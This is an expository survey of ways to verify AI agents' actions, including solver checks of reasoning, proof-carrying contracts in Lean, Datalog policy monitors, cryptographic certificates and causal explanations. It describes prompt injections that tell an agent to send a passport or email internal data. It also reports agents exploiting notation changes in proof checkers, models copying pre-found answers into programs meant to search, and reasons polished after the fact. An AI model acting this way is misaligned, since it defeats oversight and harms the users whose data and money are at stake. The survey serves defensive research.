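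On 35 puzzles from ZebraLogicBench, a published benchmark, Claude Haiku solved 80% with SymStep and 97% when the program also suggested which cell to consider next. With a chain of thought or a direct answer, it solved none, not even puzzles with only two houses. The software may have misread Haiku's answers, since Usmanova and colleagues found that it had misread those of another model, Claude Sonnet, in the baseline tests. SymStep's answers come straight from the program's own record. On 15 law-school admission questions, SymStep and direct answers both scored 100%.

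The suggestions helped more than the checks. In three runs on each of six puzzles, suggestions alone led to a correct solution every time, while checks alone did so 72% of the time. The failures came from the model looping without making progress, not from contradictions, which it rarely produced.

### How a bad justification can pass

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the translated reasoning follows from the inferred premises. The original sentences and the premises could still be wrong. The pass rates and precision figures above don't measure translation accuracy, because they count correct answers rather than correct formulas.

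Some mistranslations make an argument too permissive. The careless fee formula, for example, would pass every solver test for the 270-euro invoice. Vocabulary choices can cause subtler errors. A solver treats Delivered and Received as unrelated unless a premise links them, so a sound trace may fail because the translator used both words for the same thing. VeriCoT reduces this risk by prompting the model to reuse existing terms where it can. But a model that reuses terms too readily might translate "the carrier has collected the goods" as Delivered(i), and the solver then can't distinguish collection from delivery.

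Inconsistent premises are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. If Γ cannot be true, then neither can Γ ∧ ¬φ, so the solver's test succeeds for every φ. Suppose the premises include both c = 1700 from the ledger and c = 1760 from an email about the morning's order. They then entail that the company may pay the invoice, that it may not, and any other claim, such as that the budget is a million euros.

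VeriCoT has some protection against this. It tests for contradiction before it tests whether a step follows, so once K has become inconsistent, it reports every later step as an error. The danger is therefore greatest at the last step, which is usually the decision to act. A model might propose the premises there that suppliers invoice only after delivery and that goods on the open-orders list have not arrived. Each could be consistent with K while the two together are not. Feng and colleagues' outline of the algorithm tests the combined premise, which would catch the problem, but their more detailed description mentions only testing each candidate separately, which would miss it. Hu and colleagues explicitly require all the premises of a step to be satisfiable together, although a failure there only lowers the score.

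Other reasons have no obvious formula. The agent might write that the supplier has been patient about late payments and deserves prompt treatment this time. A translator could invent a predicate DeservesPromptPayment(s), but to the solver it would be only a name. VeriCoT can mark such a step as untranslatable, and its rate of translation failures stayed about the same when the model was allowed to revise its reasoning. VeryTrace would send the step to a model to assess. That gets more traces through the system, but a user who sees only the final "valid" can't tell which steps a program verified and which a model only judged plausible.

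### Solving first and formalising afterwards

A translator may also have a target answer before it writes any formulas, which Lyu and colleagues' method did not rule out. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens. Three reasoning models each received 100 problems from each of four sets: scheduling meetings in a calendar, planning a day of meetings across a city, logic grid puzzles, and stacking blocks. They were instructed to write a program that finds the answer, without solving the problem beforehand. Depending on the run, the program used Z3, a planning language called PDDL, or ordinary Python. The experiment produced 2,000 traces with their programs. It left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their providers release at most a summary of the reasoning.

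Another language model labelled whether each paragraph of a trace did the solver's work, which means assigning, testing or ruling out values for the unknowns. A human annotator labelled 110 paragraphs without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on 103 of them.

The models did the solver's work in 85% of traces and spent 24% of their reasoning tokens on it. In 77% of traces, these paragraphs alone contained a complete answer. Most programs nevertheless computed the answer afresh, so the effort was redundant. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took something over from the trace's answer:

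- 47 simply printed the answer that the model had already found.
- 88 searched for an answer but had some of the model's decisions written into the code.
- 28 searched in an order, or with a preference, that led to the model's answer.

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote 40 of the 47 programs of the first kind, all 40 in Python for the city-meetings problems. Models also solved problems in advance more often in Python, where they have to design the search themselves, than in Z3 or PDDL.

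Copying matters most when the model's own answer is wrong. None of the 19 programs that printed a wrong answer from the trace could correct it, whereas 32% of the 84 independent programs reached a correct answer when the model's was wrong. When the model's answer was right, all 26 programs that printed it passed the usual test, which checks only the output and so can't distinguish a program that copied the answer from one that searched for it.

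Of those 84 programs labelled independent, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the trace, so they were less independent than the label suggests. Amonkar and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling may have missed subtler copying. The model could also have misread the problem and repeated the error, since it wrote both the trace and the program. Agreement between a model's reasoning and a solver's result is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, because both may share the same initial mistake.

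The risk is probably greater for a justification than for a puzzle, because the conclusion is already fixed when the translation begins. An agent that has decided to pay because of the words "pay today" on an invoice needs only to find formulas from which MayPay(i) follows. If it finds them, the solver will confirm the deduction, and the result won't show whether the decision or the formulas came first. Amonkar and colleagues did not study agents justifying actions, so their 9% does not estimate how often this would happen.

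Amonkar and colleagues also tried to discourage the model from solving problems in its trace. Warnings in the prompt reduced the share of each trace spent on solving by only about a quarter. Giving the model five problems at once cut the tokens spent on solving by 62% per problem, but accuracy fell by about six percentage points. Hiding the values worked best. The model saw names such as Person1 and T1, and the program received the actual people and times only when it ran. This cut solving in the trace by 97% with no loss of accuracy, though they tested it on only two models and the two scheduling sets.

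The purchasing agent could use the same method. The model would write its formulas with the names COMMITTED, AMOUNT and DELIVERED, and the runtime would fill in their values from the ledger, the invoice and the warehouse's records. The model could still leave the delivery condition out of the rule. But it could not tailor the formulas to this invoice, because it would have no information about whether the goods had arrived.

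### Auditing beliefs before acting

An agent may store an unsupported belief and rely on it in many later actions. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent audit its reasoning before it acts or updates its memory. Their method, SAVER, audits with a language model rather than a solver. The agent first writes four versions of its reasoning under different instructions, such as starting from the evidence or from assumptions, and selects two that differ in structure. The auditor looks for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and unjustified inferences, and specifies what would count as a repair for each fault it finds. The agent then edits only the faulty part, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

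In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find the seating capacity of an arena and, in one version of its reasoning, guesses 3,700 from a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The auditor flags the guess as unjustified, and the agent replaces it with the capacity stated in a retrieved sentence. The same audit should flag an invoice trace that assumes delivery when no message from the warehouse confirms it.

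On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, 81.4% of SAVER's traces had no detected faults, compared with 24.9% for an ordinary chain of thought and 36.7% for a method in which several agents debate. But the same audit guided the repairs and scored the traces, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The repairs did not make the answers more accurate. SAVER answered 43.7% of the questions exactly right, compared with 44.0% when Yuan and colleagues removed the repair stage, even though the share of traces with no detected faults dropped to 33.7% without it.

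Yuan and colleagues call the repaired reasoning "faithful", meaning that the available evidence supports each step. Reasoning can meet this definition without being faithful in Barez and colleagues' sense, because an agent could repair its stated reasons until the evidence supported each one and still have chosen its answer for some other reason.

SAVER is meant for agents, but its six test sets consist of question answering and fact-checking. The VeriCoT and LogicTrack results also cover questions and inferences, and the SymStep results cover puzzles, exam questions and arithmetic. VeryTrace's robot tasks come closest to actions, because a simulator carries out the finished plan and reports whether the robot reached its target. Amonkar and colleagues include plans for stacking blocks, but as problems to formalise. None of these experiments had an agent make a payment, send a message or change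 a record outside a test environment, where facts may be missing or out of date and a wrong step may be hard to undo.

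## Proofs attached to individual actions

When a language model translates an agent's reasons into formulas, it also determines what the solver checks, and it may produce formulas that favor the action. In other designs, people fix the specification before the agent starts, the runtime derives from it what must hold for each action, and the agent must supply a proof of this before the action can run.

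### Proof-carrying code

The approach began in computer security, as a way to determine whether a program from an untrusted source is safe to run. A signature identifies the sender but does not show what the program does, and analysing an arbitrary program for safety is hard. In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which shifts that analysis to the program's producer. The recipient sets a safety policy, and the producer sends the program with a proof that it meets the policy. The recipient only has to check the proof before running the program.

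The program and the recipient's policy determine what the proof must establish, so the producer cannot choose it. Ciliberto and colleagues describe the statement to be proved as the program's weakest precondition for that policy, which is the least that must be true beforehand to guarantee that the program respects the policy. For a program that adds 250 to a total that must not exceed 2,000, the weakest precondition is that the total is at most 1,750. If somebody alters the program so that it adds 400, the statement changes too, and the old proof no longer applies.

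Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof for each tool call, and the agent can decide on its next call after seeing the result of the last one. A proof about the whole agent would be much harder, because it would have to cover everything a large neural network might do during a long task.

### What the agent has to prove

In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandboxed execution system that keeps custody of the money and documents the task needs and carries out every tool call. The parties first agree on a contract. They may be a client and a company that supplies an agent, or one person may bind their own assistant. For the purchasing agent, the contract would contain:

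- a recorded state x, which covers what the tools report about commitments, suppliers and deliveries;
- clauses C(x) that must hold at every moment, in this case x.spent ≤ 2000;
- for each tool, a model D(x, x′) of the states x′ that may occur during a call that starts in x;
- a view, View(x), which is the part of the state that the agent may see;
- a control step, which the Airlock runs by itself between the agent's calls to wait, correct the state or end the contract;
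- a test for whether the contract is in force.

A tool model can be coarse. The payment model might allow commitments to stay at 1,700 euros or to rise to 1,950 plus any fee between 0 and 40, without describing how the bank calculates the fee. But it must include states that occur partway through the call and changes that the call doesn't cause, such as a price that moves during the call.

When the agent requests a call, the Airlock forms the obligation from these parts. If v is what the agent sees, the obligation is

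```
∀x [ View(x) = v ∧ C(x)  →  ( ∃x′ D(x,x′)  ∧  ∀x′ ( D(x,x′) → C(x′) ) ) ]
```

where x ranges over states in which the contract is in force. The agent must consider every state that fits what it sees, not just the actual one, because it can't tell them apart. From each of these states, every outcome in the tool's model must satisfy the clauses.

The part ∃x′ D(x,x′) requires the model to include at least one outcome. Without it, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, since a statement about all of its outcomes is true when there are none. It also lets the parties attach conditions to a tool. For example, the company can define the payment model to have no outcomes unless the supplier is approved and someone has confirmed delivery. An agent that can't prove Delivered(i) then can't prove the obligation.

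The state may also change while the agent works on its proof, so each request refers to a particular view and specifies how many control steps may pass before the call runs. The proof must cover every state those steps could produce, and the Airlock discards the request if the call has not run within that number of steps.

It matters that the Airlock writes the statement itself. If a submitted definition can replace the obligation with "True", the proof is trivial and has nothing to do with the action. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Paglieri and colleagues of agents exploiting changes to notation in a system that accepted proofs.

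If the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock carries out the call and returns the result. Otherwise, the call doesn't run, and the agent receives an error message like a compiler's. The agent can then repair the proof or try something else.

### Proving that the invoice fits

Ciliberto and colleagues write their contracts and proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The budget part of the purchasing agent's obligation might look like this:

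```
theorem pay_fits : ∀ f : Nat, f ≤ 40 → 1700 + 250 + f ≤ 2000 := by
  intro f h
  omega
```

The Airlock supplies the first line, up to `:=`. The agent supplies the other two lines. They introduce an arbitrary fee f and the assumption that it is at most 40, then call `omega`, a standard procedure for this kind of arithmetic. The procedure constructs a full derivation, and Lean's checker verifies it.

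Now suppose the bank may charge up to 60 euros. The statement is then false, because a fee of 51 euros would bring the total to 2,001, and so it has no proof. The Airlock refuses the payment even if the actual fee would have been 5 euros, because the obligation covers every fee that the model allows.

The agent may be able to change the call instead. In one of the paper's examples, a payment service lets the agent set a spending limit that includes fees. If the agent sets the limit at 300 euros, it has to prove only that 1,700 + 300 ≤ 2,000. The service pays the supplier if the fee is at most 50 euros and otherwise declines the charge.

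The proof is harder when the agent can observe less. If the agent could see only that commitments are at most 1,750 euros, it would have to allow for a total of 2,040 euros, including the original fee of up to 40, and the Airlock would refuse a payment that is in fact within budget. Delay also makes the proof harder. Suppose a metered service can add up to 5 euros to commitments during each control step, ignoring any charge during the payment itself. The agent can then prove that the invoice still fits after two steps, when commitments may have reached 1,710 euros, but not after three.

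### Why the clauses hold throughout

The main result, Theorem 1, concerns the whole run of the agent. It rests on four assumptions:

- A1, sound checking: if the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true.
- A2, coverage: the tool models include every state that can actually occur during a call they cover.
- A3, initialisation and control: the control step puts the contract into force only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and its own later operations keep them satisfied.
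- A4, execution integrity: the Airlock follows its algorithm. In particular, each operation begins where the last one ended, and a call runs only with the tool and input named in an accepted proof, at most once, and within the permitted delay.

With x(τ) for the state at time τ, the theorem is

```
A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4  →  C(x(τ)) at every instant τ from the start of the contract until it closes
```

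for any agent and any sequence of requests and attempted proofs.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove this by induction on the operations that the Airlock runs. The contract comes into force through a control step, so by A2 and A3 it begins in a state that satisfies the clauses. If a later control step begins in such a state, A3 guarantees that every state in its model satisfies the clauses, and A2 rules out any other state.

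If the operation is a tool call, A4 implies that the checker accepted a proof of its obligation, so the obligation is true by A1. The obligation covers every compliant state that fits the agent's view and every state that the permitted control steps could produce from there. The actual state x must be one of these. Every outcome in the tool's model therefore satisfies the clauses, and A2 again excludes any other outcome. An operation of any kind therefore ends in a compliant state, and the next operation begins there.

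In this argument the agent is only a source of requests, so it doesn't matter whether it is honest, confused or under someone else's control. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent gets anything done, because its clauses hold even for an agent that never finds a proof and so never acts.

The same method can release a payment when work is complete. In the paper's travel contract, the Airlock holds 300 euros for a travel agency until its agent has booked three nights and obtained a visa. The tool that releases the money requires proof of both, so a claim made while the visa is pending fails. Once the visa arrives, the agent can prove that the work is complete and collect the money without the client's approval. If the visa application fails or the contract expires, the Airlock refunds the client.

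### From the record to the world

Theorem 1 concerns recorded states, but the company cares about money. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add an actual world w, a relation that holds when the record x correctly describes w, and a predicate Safe(w) for the protection that the parties want. For the company, Safe(w) might mean that actual charges never exceed 2,000 euros. The clauses protect the world under two further assumptions. Fidelity to the world, A5, requires the record to describe the world when the contract starts and to keep doing so throughout each operation. Adequacy, A6, requires that

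x describes w ∧ C(x) → Safe(w)

so that any world a compliant record describes is a safe one.

Their payment ledger shows how a designer can establish both. The Airlock writes down the full limit of each payment *before* it instructs the payment service. If it waited for a receipt, the service could charge the account while the ledger still showed the money as free. Entries also remain after a request times out, because the service may have received it. For each payment, then,

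amount charged ≤ limit given to the service ≤ amount reserved in the ledger.

Adding up all payments, actual charges are at most the reserved total, which the clauses keep at or below 2,000 euros.

This argument holds only if the Airlock alone can issue payment instructions and the payment service respects its limits. The first condition would rule out cases like the 60-euro paper order that another department placed without updating the ledger. For the second, the parties have to obtain a commitment from the payment service's provider or accept the risk, because they don't build the service themselves.

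Some records are harder to secure, because a signature on a confirmation doesn't make it true. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a hotel confirms a booking and later cancels it. A record that the hotel *sent a confirmation* is still true, but a record that the room *is held* becomes false, even though the record itself hasn't changed. The parties have to decide which of these a field means before anyone can check its fidelity.

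A proof may depend on a subjective rating from a language model. The travel contract requires hotels with a rating of at least 7, and the parties choose a fixed model and prompt to produce the ratings. When the agent asks again about a hotel rated 5, the Airlock returns the recorded rating, so the agent can't get a higher one by repeating the request. But a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the model. The proof would then correctly establish that the recorded rating is high enough, even though the family could end up in a bad hotel.

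The agent must also have no way around the Airlock. Suppose it could log in to the company's bank and pay someone 500 euros directly. If the ledger didn't change, it would no longer describe the world. If it did change, it would exceed the budget. Tool models that left out this possibility would violate coverage, and if they included it, no call could pass while such a payment might happen during it. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add isolation, A7, under which the agent affects the protected system only through requests that the Airlock carries out. They propose doing this with a sandbox that has no access to the Airlock's files or credentials, and no network connection except, where the contract allows it, to the agent's model provider. The provider receives everything the agent sends it, so a contract that restricts who may see a document must account for that.

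### When the specification misses the intention

Even if all seven assumptions hold, the contract may not capture everything the parties wanted, because adequacy relates its clauses to a formal predicate, Safe, which can itself be incomplete. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates or destinations. Every call could satisfy this contract and the trip could still be unusable.

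Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Its formal goal requires a booked hotel for each of the three nights and a granted visa, and its clauses limit the spending, the hotel ratings and the disclosure of the passport. No clause restricts where the hotels are. Three well-rated hotels in three countries would satisfy the goal, and the agency could collect its payment. The contract is only an illustration, but they wrote it with care, and most people who draft such contracts will have less experience with formal logic.

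These gaps matter more when an agent pursues its own objective while complying with the clauses. An agency that earns a commission has a reason to look for bookings that satisfy the wording but are worse for the family. A party to a negotiation could also propose clauses that are consistent but favour it in ways the other parties don't expect.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI systems to draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but that nobody would want. Such a system might show the family a trip with mismatched dates before they sign. This seems useful because people often find it easier to recognise a bad example than to notice a missing condition. But it helps only with the gaps the search finds, and its developers would still need to test how many it finds. Reusing reviewed templates for common tasks such as payments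 could also help.

### Effects without motives

The proof for the invoice contains no information about why the agent chose to pay. The agent that pays whenever it reads "pay today" can submit the same two lines of Lean. A separate program can even write the proof after the agent has decided.

The theorem deliberately doesn't require the agent's reasoning to be honest, and the guarantee depends on this. Otherwise, somebody would have to establish honesty for every new model and every way of manipulating it. The paper illustrates the advantage with a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. A message tells the travel agent to send the client's passport to x@visa.io, and the agent tries to comply. The Airlock doesn't detect the attack, but it blocks the email because the address doesn't belong to the approved consulate.

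A proof guarantees only what the clauses cover, as in the example of the hotel that pays a commission. It also gives an investigator no evidence about whether the agent can be trusted with a task that has fewer clauses.

Failed attempts might be more revealing, since an agent that keeps trying to send a passport to a stranger plainly has a problem. But as Ciliberto and colleagues describe it, the log that both parties can read contains state readings and *accepted* requests. The family would see that the passport went to the consulate, but not that the agent first tried to send it elsewhere. A designer could easily log rejected requests too, and they would probably be worth keeping.

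### Letting the runtime decide by rule

A runtime can also decide whether to permit an action without a proof from the agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, FORGE, whose users write rules in Datalog. In this language, originally developed for database queries, a program can always compute every consequence of a finite set of facts. Before each action, FORGE derives what follows from the rules and the recorded facts. It blocks the action if it can derive Deny, allows it if it can derive only Allow, and applies a default if it can derive neither.

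FORGE also records which earlier events may have influenced an action. In the paper's main example, an agent has to summarise a vendor's document, which contains hidden instructions to email internal data to an outsider. The agent reads the document and a confidential file, then tries to send the email. Part of the policy is

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
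Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and commas mean "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and similar rules define HasSecret. The email depends on both files, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE would allow the same email if it depended only on public documents.

This comes closer to the agent's reasons than a proof about effects does, but "depends on" means only that the agent produced or observed one event before the other and that the first *may* have influenced the second. If the agent reads the words "pay today" before it pays, the payment depends on them, whether or not they made any difference. Every invoice is text from an outsider, so a rule against tainted payments would block every invoice payment. The company would need a more selective rule, such as one that permits a tainted payment if the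 warehouse has confirmed delivery.

Like the AgentSpeak program, FORGE treats a missing delivery record as a "no", so the agent can't fill the gap with a convenient premise the way VeriCoT's language model could.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, use more specialised rules for agents that look for security weaknesses. Such an agent may have to attack its client's website but must leave everyone else's alone. Before each action, a monitor checks that the target is in scope, that the contract allows this type of action and does not explicitly forbid it, that the budget permits it, and that any declared disclosure goes to an authorised recipient.

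In their example, a client permits an agent to test all subdomains of example.com with two types of read-only request. One permitted request returns a redirect to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor blocks the agent from following it, because the new address is out of scope. It also blocks a request to submit data to the client's own login page, because the contract doesn't allow that type of request.

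Turning the client's instructions into rules required decisions that the client may never have considered. A subdomain of example.com might point to another company's server, and "all subdomains" doesn't specify whether the agent may test it. The contract's author has to decide, and the monitor will enforce that decision.

David and colleagues prove that every sequence of actions the monitor allows satisfies the contract, whatever the agent does. The theorem assumes that every relevant action reaches the monitor, with a correct description, before it is carried out. It doesn't cover the contents of permitted messages. If the purchasing agent could write in a payment's reference field, it could put confidential information there, and the monitor would miss the disclosure unless the payment tool declared it.

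A rule works as well as a proof for the 250-euro invoice, because the runtime can add 1,700, 250 and 40 itself. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that proofs are more useful when nobody has worked out the right rule in advance. To keep a three-night trip within 2,000 euros, for example, someone might limit each night to 600. That rule is safe, but it rejects one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which would cost 1,900. They prove that their obligation is the most permissive safe test. Any rule that uses the same view and never admits an unsafe call, as judged by the tool models, admits only calls whose obligation is true. The obligation can also cover conditions that no program can decide in general, because the Airlock only has to check the proofs it receives. The agent has to find those proofs, and it may fail to find one for a safe call.

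### Certificates that keep the data private

A proof in Lean refers to facts such as the company's commitments, which the company may not want to show to a bank or supplier. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes evidence that others can check without seeing all the data. The method turns a condition into arithmetic and uses cryptography to show that the arithmetic is correct.

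In the arithmetic, 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. The translation goes as follows:

| Condition | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| t = u | (t − u)² |
| φ and ψ | φ + ψ |
| φ or ψ | φ × ψ |
| a value is in range | 0 if it is, 1 if not |
| φ for every entry in a table | the sum of φ over the entries |

The squared difference between two values is 0 only if the values are equal. Since no term is negative, a sum is 0 only if every term is 0, while a product is 0 if any factor is 0.

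Suppose p is 1 if the supplier is approved and q is 1 if delivery is confirmed, and both are 0 otherwise. The company's rules become

(p − 1)² + (q − 1)² + r

where r is 0 if 1,700 + 250 + 40 is at most 2,000, and 1 if not. For the present invoice the result is 0 + 0 + 0, so the payment is within the rules. Without confirmed delivery it is 0 + 1 + 0, and the condition fails.

Gabbay's method can also represent a calculation with several steps. His example is a table of powers, in which the entry for 2² = 4 must point to an entry for 2¹ = 2, which must point to one for 2⁰ = 1. A table with only 2² = 4 fails the check, even though that entry is correct, because the earlier entries that establish it are missing.

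A real system would compile the condition into polynomial equations suited to a cryptographic method. The agent, or a program working for it, would then produce a short certificate that some private data w exists for which

R(public data, w) = 0

where R is the compiled condition for this action. The recipient checks the certificate and rejects the action if the check fails. It doesn't have to repeat the calculation, and in some versions it learns nothing about w. A bank could thus confirm that a payment fits the company's budget without learning how much the company has committed.

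Such a certificate relies on cryptographic assumptions and leaves a small chance that a false claim passes, unlike a derivation that a checker follows step by step. Its meaning also depends on how w is linked to real facts. If q is part of the private data and nothing connects it to the warehouse's records, the agent can set it to 1. Requiring the warehouse's signature as part of the condition would prevent this. As Gabbay notes, a certificate can't show that the policy was wisely chosen or that the compiler translated it correctly.

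Wang's *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, another 2026 proposal, uses "proof" to mean a bundle of evidence such as approval receipts and recorded assumptions, so it is less similar than its name suggests.

### What has been tried on working agents

Of these four systems, FORGE has the clearest practical evidence. Palumbo and colleagues implemented it and tested it on prompt injections, customer-service tasks and approvals among several agents. They compared it with an existing defence that tracks information flow on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with injection attacks. They report that attacks succeeded about as often under both, but that agents using FORGE completed substantially more tasks. FORGE can also translate a policy from ordinary language into Datalog, but this brings back the problem of translation accuracy. The guarantee also depends on the policy expressing what the user intended.

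David and colleagues list mainly formal contributions: a contract language, theorems about enforcing and combining contracts, and limits on what a monitor can guarantee. Lean has checked the core theorems, but that leaves open whether a given deployment intercepts every action. For instance, an operating-system monitor can detect which server an agent contacts, but not which type of request it makes once the connection is encrypted.

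Gabbay's certificates remain a proposal. He has proved that translating the conditions into arithmetic preserves their meaning, but the practical compiler, the templates for common actions and the performance tests are future work.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published Lean proofs of their results and an implementation, but the travel agent's session in their paper is an illustration with schematic proofs, not an experiment. They say an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find the proofs in time, and whether they get useful work done at an acceptable cost. They also want evaluations to report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, because an Airlock that refused every request would have no violations.

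## Causal models as justifications of actions

Two agents can submit the same proof for a payment even if one pays because the goods arrived and the other because the invoice contains the words "pay today". A causal justification should distinguish these cases. It uses a structural causal model to identify which factors, if changed, would have changed the agent's action.

### Building the model

One starts by choosing variables. For the purchasing agent these might be Approved, Delivered and Within, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no, and an action with three possible values. The next step is to write an equation for the action:

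```
Action = pay      if Approved = 1, Within = 1 and Delivered = 1
         hold     if Approved = 1, Within = 1 and Delivered = 0
         refuse   otherwise
```

Someone who knows the agent's program can write the equation for the agent's action by hand. Otherwise, a learning algorithm can fit the equation to past runs, but only if the factors varied separately. If every past invoice had both an approved supplier and a confirmed delivery, or neither, the records can't show which of the two the agent responds to.

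With the equation in place, one changes each factor in turn and computes the action again. A factor passes the but-for test if the result would not have occurred without it. In notation, X = x passes for a result φ if some other value x′ gives

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ

where M is the model, u the circumstances, and [X ← x′] the intervention that sets X to x′. For the 250-euro invoice all three factors are 1 and the agent pays. Changing any one of them stops the payment, so all three pass.

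The last step is to report a contrast. Setting Delivered to 0 makes the agent hold the invoice, while setting Approved or Within to 0 makes it refuse. So the agent paid *rather than held* the invoice because delivery was confirmed, and paid *rather than refused* it because the supplier was approved and the total was within budget. Winikoff's contrastive explanations similarly select from the reasons in an agent's program. A causal model can do this without access to the program if its equations are right.

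Some methods called causal explanation do not apply the but-for test. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) extends a method that answers "why" questions from a causal graph. In one example, the method attributes Hans's poor mobility to ill health, and the ill health mainly to old age, while noting that he eats well. The method compares each factor with the population average and looks up whether the factor raises or lowers the result. A factor can therefore count as a reason because its effect was in the observed direction, even if Hans's mobility would have been poor without it. Dhami and Kersting acknowledge that their "why" is not directly tied to counterfactuals.

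### When either fault would have been enough

Suppose a supplier that is not on the approved list sends an invoice for 400 euros. The goods have arrived, but with the full fee the total would be 2,140 euros. The agent refuses, and the but-for test gives:

| Change | Action |
|---|---|
| None | refuse |
| Approved ← 1 | refuse |
| Within ← 1 | refuse |
| Approved ← 1 and Within ← 1 | pay |

When either of two faults is enough for a refusal, removing only one of them does not change the outcome. Philosophers call such a result overdetermined. If a justification relied on testing factors one at a time, nothing would count as a cause of the refusal.

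Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a fuller definition of an actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular event. It exists in versions from 2001, 2005 and 2015. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, use the latest, known as the modified definition. X = x, where X may contain several variables, is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

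- AC1: X = x and φ both actually hold.
- AC2: for some set W of variables with actual values w\*, and some alternative x′, [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ holds.
- AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2 allows one to hold some variables at their actual values while changing X. The set W is called the witness.

For the refused invoice, changing both faults together leads to payment, even with an empty witness W. Neither fault satisfies AC2 alone, because holding W at its actual values cannot repair the other fault. The pair is therefore the actual cause, and each fault is only part of it. The 2001 and 2005 versions let W take non-actual values, within limits. Setting Within to 1 then makes payment depend on Approved, and the same holds with the two variables swapped, so each fault counts as a cause by itself.

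The witness matters when one fault takes effect before the other. Suppose the agent looks at the supplier list first and computes the total only for approved suppliers:

```
ListFails   = 1 if Approved = 0, otherwise 0
BudgetFails = 1 if Approved = 1 and Within = 0, otherwise 0
Refuse      = 1 if ListFails = 1 or BudgetFails = 1, otherwise 0
```

For the 400-euro invoice, ListFails is 1 and BudgetFails is 0, because the agent never reached the budget check. If we set only Approved to 1, the budget check fails and the agent still refuses. But if we also hold BudgetFails at its actual value of 0, the agent no longer refuses. The missing approval is therefore an actual cause by itself, with BudgetFails as the witness. The exceeded budget is not a cause, because the failed list check produces the refusal whatever the budget is.

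With three or four factors, a program can try every combination. For larger models, the difficulty of deciding whether something is a cause depends on the version of the definition. Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed in 2002 that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete under the 2001 definition, and NP-complete if every variable has only two values. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues later showed that it is D₂ᴾ-complete under the 2005 definition. Halpern showed that it is Dᴾ-complete under the modified definition, and NP-complete if the cause is a single variable.

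A problem in NP may require a long search, but a proposed solution, here a witness and an alternative value, is quick to check. Dᴾ also requires showing that some other search has no solution, which AC3 requires when X has several parts. The problems in Σ₂ᴾ and D₂ᴾ are probably harder, because they involve one search inside another. The modified definition is therefore the easiest of the three to apply, though every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

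### Causes among several agents

When several agents contribute to a result, people may ask which of them could have prevented it. Kerkhove and colleagues connect this question with actual causation. They turn a causal model into a causal concurrent game, a tree in which agents choose their actions in the order the model's equations require. Each path through the tree corresponds to a set of interventions on the model.

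In the paper's example, a car with a distracted driver is approaching an obstacle. A detection system signals the obstacle to a driving assistant, which brakes, and there is no collision. Without the signal, neither the assistant nor the driver would have braked, so the signal is a but-for cause of there being no collision. In the game, the detection system has a strategy that leads to a collision, as long as the others act as the equations describe.

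Kerkhove and colleagues state that this correspondence holds in general for but-for causes, but their proofs don't address minimality. For example, the driver and the detection system together also have a strategy that leads to a collision, yet they are not jointly an actual cause, because AC3 excludes a pair when one member suffices. The correspondence therefore also requires that no smaller group has such a strategy.

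If a cause needs a witness, the game can confirm it only when the witness is already known. Each game also covers only one set of circumstances, and the equations must be deterministic and free of loops. The games grow quickly with the number of agents. The car's three agents, with two choices each, produce 13 states, but 20 such agents would produce more than a million final states.

Designers often want to change a rule instead of a single value. *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, by Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, therefore defines an intervention as replacing a component's rule. A company could ask whether some permitted change to the budget rule would guarantee that the agent never refuses an approved supplier. The paper's logic also allows reasoning about one part of a system at a time. If the company changes only the budget component and keeps its declared interface with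 the rest of the system the same, facts already established about the supplier list still hold. For any finite run, the paper's notion of a cause agrees with Halpern and Pearl's in a model built from that run.

### Systems that produce causal explanations

Much of the work on explaining agents with causal models concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Madumal and colleagues introduced action influence models in 2020 to explain such agents. A designer draws a graph of how quantities in the environment affect each other and labels its arrows with the agent's actions. A learning algorithm then fits equations for these effects to data from the agent's runs.

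The explanation follows the arrows from an action towards the reward. For the purchasing agent, the explanation might be that paying the invoice keeps the supplier delivering, which keeps the warehouse stocked. To answer "Why not hold the invoice?", one compares this chain with the one that starts from holding the invoice. This kind of answer gives the action's purpose, whereas the model in the previous examples gives the facts that triggered the action.

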